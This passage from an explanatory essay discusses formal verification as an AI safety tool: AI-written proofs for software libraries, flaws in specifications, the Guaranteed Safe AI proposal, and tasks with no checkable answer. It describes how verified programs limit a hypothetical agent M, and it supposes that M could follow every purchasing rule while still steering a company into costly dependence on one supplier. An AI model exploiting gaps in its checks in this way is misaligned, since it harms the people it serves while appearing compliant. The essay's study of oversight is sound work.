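The same method works for programs. Developers often look for crashes by fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Like M's 1,000 refusals, a long run without a crash is evidence from a sample. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, turned existing fuzzing tests into proofs for 123 open-source libraries.

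EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where fuzz tests feed data into a library. For each one, Claude proved that the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without crashing, misusing memory or failing any of the checks its programmers wrote into the code. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could not test them all.

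Claude proved these properties for the compiled file that a processor runs, so a compiler mistake can't invalidate them. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs fill about 180 million lines of Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, or about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. While writing them, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes. One was a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

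A library can run without crashing and still give wrong results, so for a few programs Claude proved more than the absence of crashes. It showed that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter matches a formal description of how Python behaves. The team ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both this interpreter and the standard version of Python, and 99.95% gave the same result. The remaining 850 or so were known edge cases. The proof covers every program in that part of the language, but the evidence that the formal description matches real Python comes partly from a sample of programs.

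OpenNET also lists risks that the proofs don't cover, such as several threads running at once, libraries loaded while the program runs, and faulty hardware. The compiled files were for RISC-V processors, but most servers and many laptops use x86 chips, which run a different file compiled from the same source. x86 is harder to model, but *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two companies believe is the first published computer-checked proof covering a whole Linux process on x86.

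Developers can use the same technique to limit what M does as an agent. Suppose M can issue refunds only by sending an order number and an amount to a small program, which pays only if the order exists and its total refunds would not exceed what the customer paid. A proof that the program enforces these conditions would guarantee that refunds never exceed payments, whatever M outputs and even if another model replaces it, although M could still refund customers who don't deserve it. If M has no other way to communicate, it also can't give anyone a recipe for a nerve agent. The developer could then truthfully say that the system never gives out such a recipe, but M could only handle refunds and would no longer be able to hold a conversation.

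### What a person still has to check

Suppose a customer wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. For the input 3, 1, 2, the output 1, 2, 3 meets the specification, but so does 5, 6, 7. A program that always returns an empty list also meets it, and its author could prove that it does. Requiring the output to contain the same numbers as the input would help, but a program could still turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The specification also has to require every number to appear as often in the output as in the input.

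Experts make such mistakes too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a set of 161 programming tasks with specifications in Lean. They judged 80 of the specifications arguably wrong, although CLEVER's creators had accepted every one. An AI could write a program that does the wrong thing and still produce a valid proof that it meets one of those specifications.

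Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes the same bottleneck at Succinct, a cryptography company that used Claude to formalise 30 pages of new arguments about a proof system. The models wrote the proofs largely on their own, and the work exposed an error in the paper being formalised. People spent most of their time on the statements and definitions. Claude kept changing the order of phrases like "for every" and "there is", which can turn "every lock has a key that opens it" into "one key opens every lock". It also defined cheating provers that knew less than a real attacker would, so a protocol proved safe against them could still be unsafe in practice. Dalal recommends that people write the statements by hand and leave only the proofs to the model.

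A statement can also be too long to check easily. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, discusses a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem about symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the formal statement means, and the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The post also covers the hundreds of mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. According to the post, 290 theorems came with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code clearly doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

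For software, someone also has to check that the proof's model of the machine matches the real one. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of zlib verified in Lean. According to the results quoted on jmason.ie (2026), 105 million runs revealed no memory errors in the application's own code, but they did reveal two bugs outside what the proofs cover. One was in a part of the program that had no specification. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software the program needs to run, which the proofs assumed to be correct.

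These gaps are much smaller than the ones in a test score, and an auditor can list them. But they matter more as proofs become easier to produce. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the hard part of verification is now choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. Their company sells this kind of work, but the CLEVER audit and Dalal's experience both support their argument.

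### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed extending this approach to AI systems that act in the physical world. Their framework has a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Anthropic's software proofs have the same structure: the world model describes a processor and operating system, and the specification is that the program doesn't crash.

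For a physical example, suppose an AI controls a robot arm in a factory, and the specification is that the arm never hits anyone while moving. The arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop and travels up to 0.2 metres in that time. In the world model, people move at up to 2 metres per second, so a person can cover another 0.6 metres before the arm stops. Together they can close a gap of 0.8 metres, so a small program that brakes the arm whenever anybody comes within 0.9 metres will always stop it in time. Proving this doesn't require predicting where people will go or understanding the AI. The proof fails if somebody runs at 4 metres per second or the sensor misses a person.

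The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed the idea with £59 million for a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple directed. Some doubted early on that anyone could write all the proofs, since verifying even modest software used to take experts years. The results of 2026 have largely removed that doubt for mathematics and for many programs. They help much less with the world model, because a hospital, for example, has no published manual describing how it works, as a processor does.

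Critics see this as the fundamental problem. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has models or measurements of things like the human body accurate enough for a proof about them to hold in the real world. Writing the specification is just as difficult. To prove that M's medical advice never harms anyone, an auditor would need a formal definition of harm that covers side effects, false hope and delayed visits to a doctor. A definition with a gap could be as useless as the sorting specification, and the gap would be much harder to spot.

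Proponents reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete or exact. It can allow for a range of possibilities, as the factory model does with people's movements, and cover only what matters for safety. AI systems can help write it, and people can review it. Operators can also watch for events that the model rules out and switch to a simple backup controller when one occurs. Proponents add that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit, so others can criticise them.

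This is a good reply for robot arms, power grids and other systems with a few measurable quantities that have to stay within limits, but it is much weaker for a chatbot. If the model of a factory is cautious, the arm loses a little time whenever someone walks past. But a cautious model of a chatbot's readers would have to assume that somebody might misunderstand or misuse almost any text, so giving no answer might be the only option that could be proved safe.

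### Tasks without a checkable answer

The usefulness of this arrangement therefore depends on whether someone can state in advance what a right answer is, in terms a program can test. When they can, M can factor numbers, prove theorems, write a sorting program or fill in a timetable, and the auditor can largely ignore how M works.

Many tasks are only partly checkable. If M recommends a medicine, a program can confirm that the dose is below the maximum for the patient's weight and that the drug doesn't clash with others on the patient's list, but it can't confirm the diagnosis. A program can also check that every quotation in a legal brief appears in the cited judgment, but the court has to decide whether the argument is persuasive. These checks catch some serious mistakes, but a user could easily mistake a passed check for approval of the whole answer.

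An auditor can check a forecast only after the event. If M puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 80%, a dry day doesn't prove it wrong, so the auditor needs many forecasts to judge M. That track record is a sample, with the same weaknesses as other samples. Advice about whether to accept a job or end a marriage may be impossible to check even later, because nobody sees how the other choice would have turned out.

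Actions over a long period are the hardest to check. Suppose M handles a company's purchasing for a year, and a verified program ensures that every order is within budget and goes to an approved supplier. M could follow these rules and still gradually make the company dependent on one supplier, which then doubles its prices. Someone could add a rule against that, but only after thinking of it. An auditor who confirmed that all 10,000 orders followed the rules might still not know whether M had served the company well.
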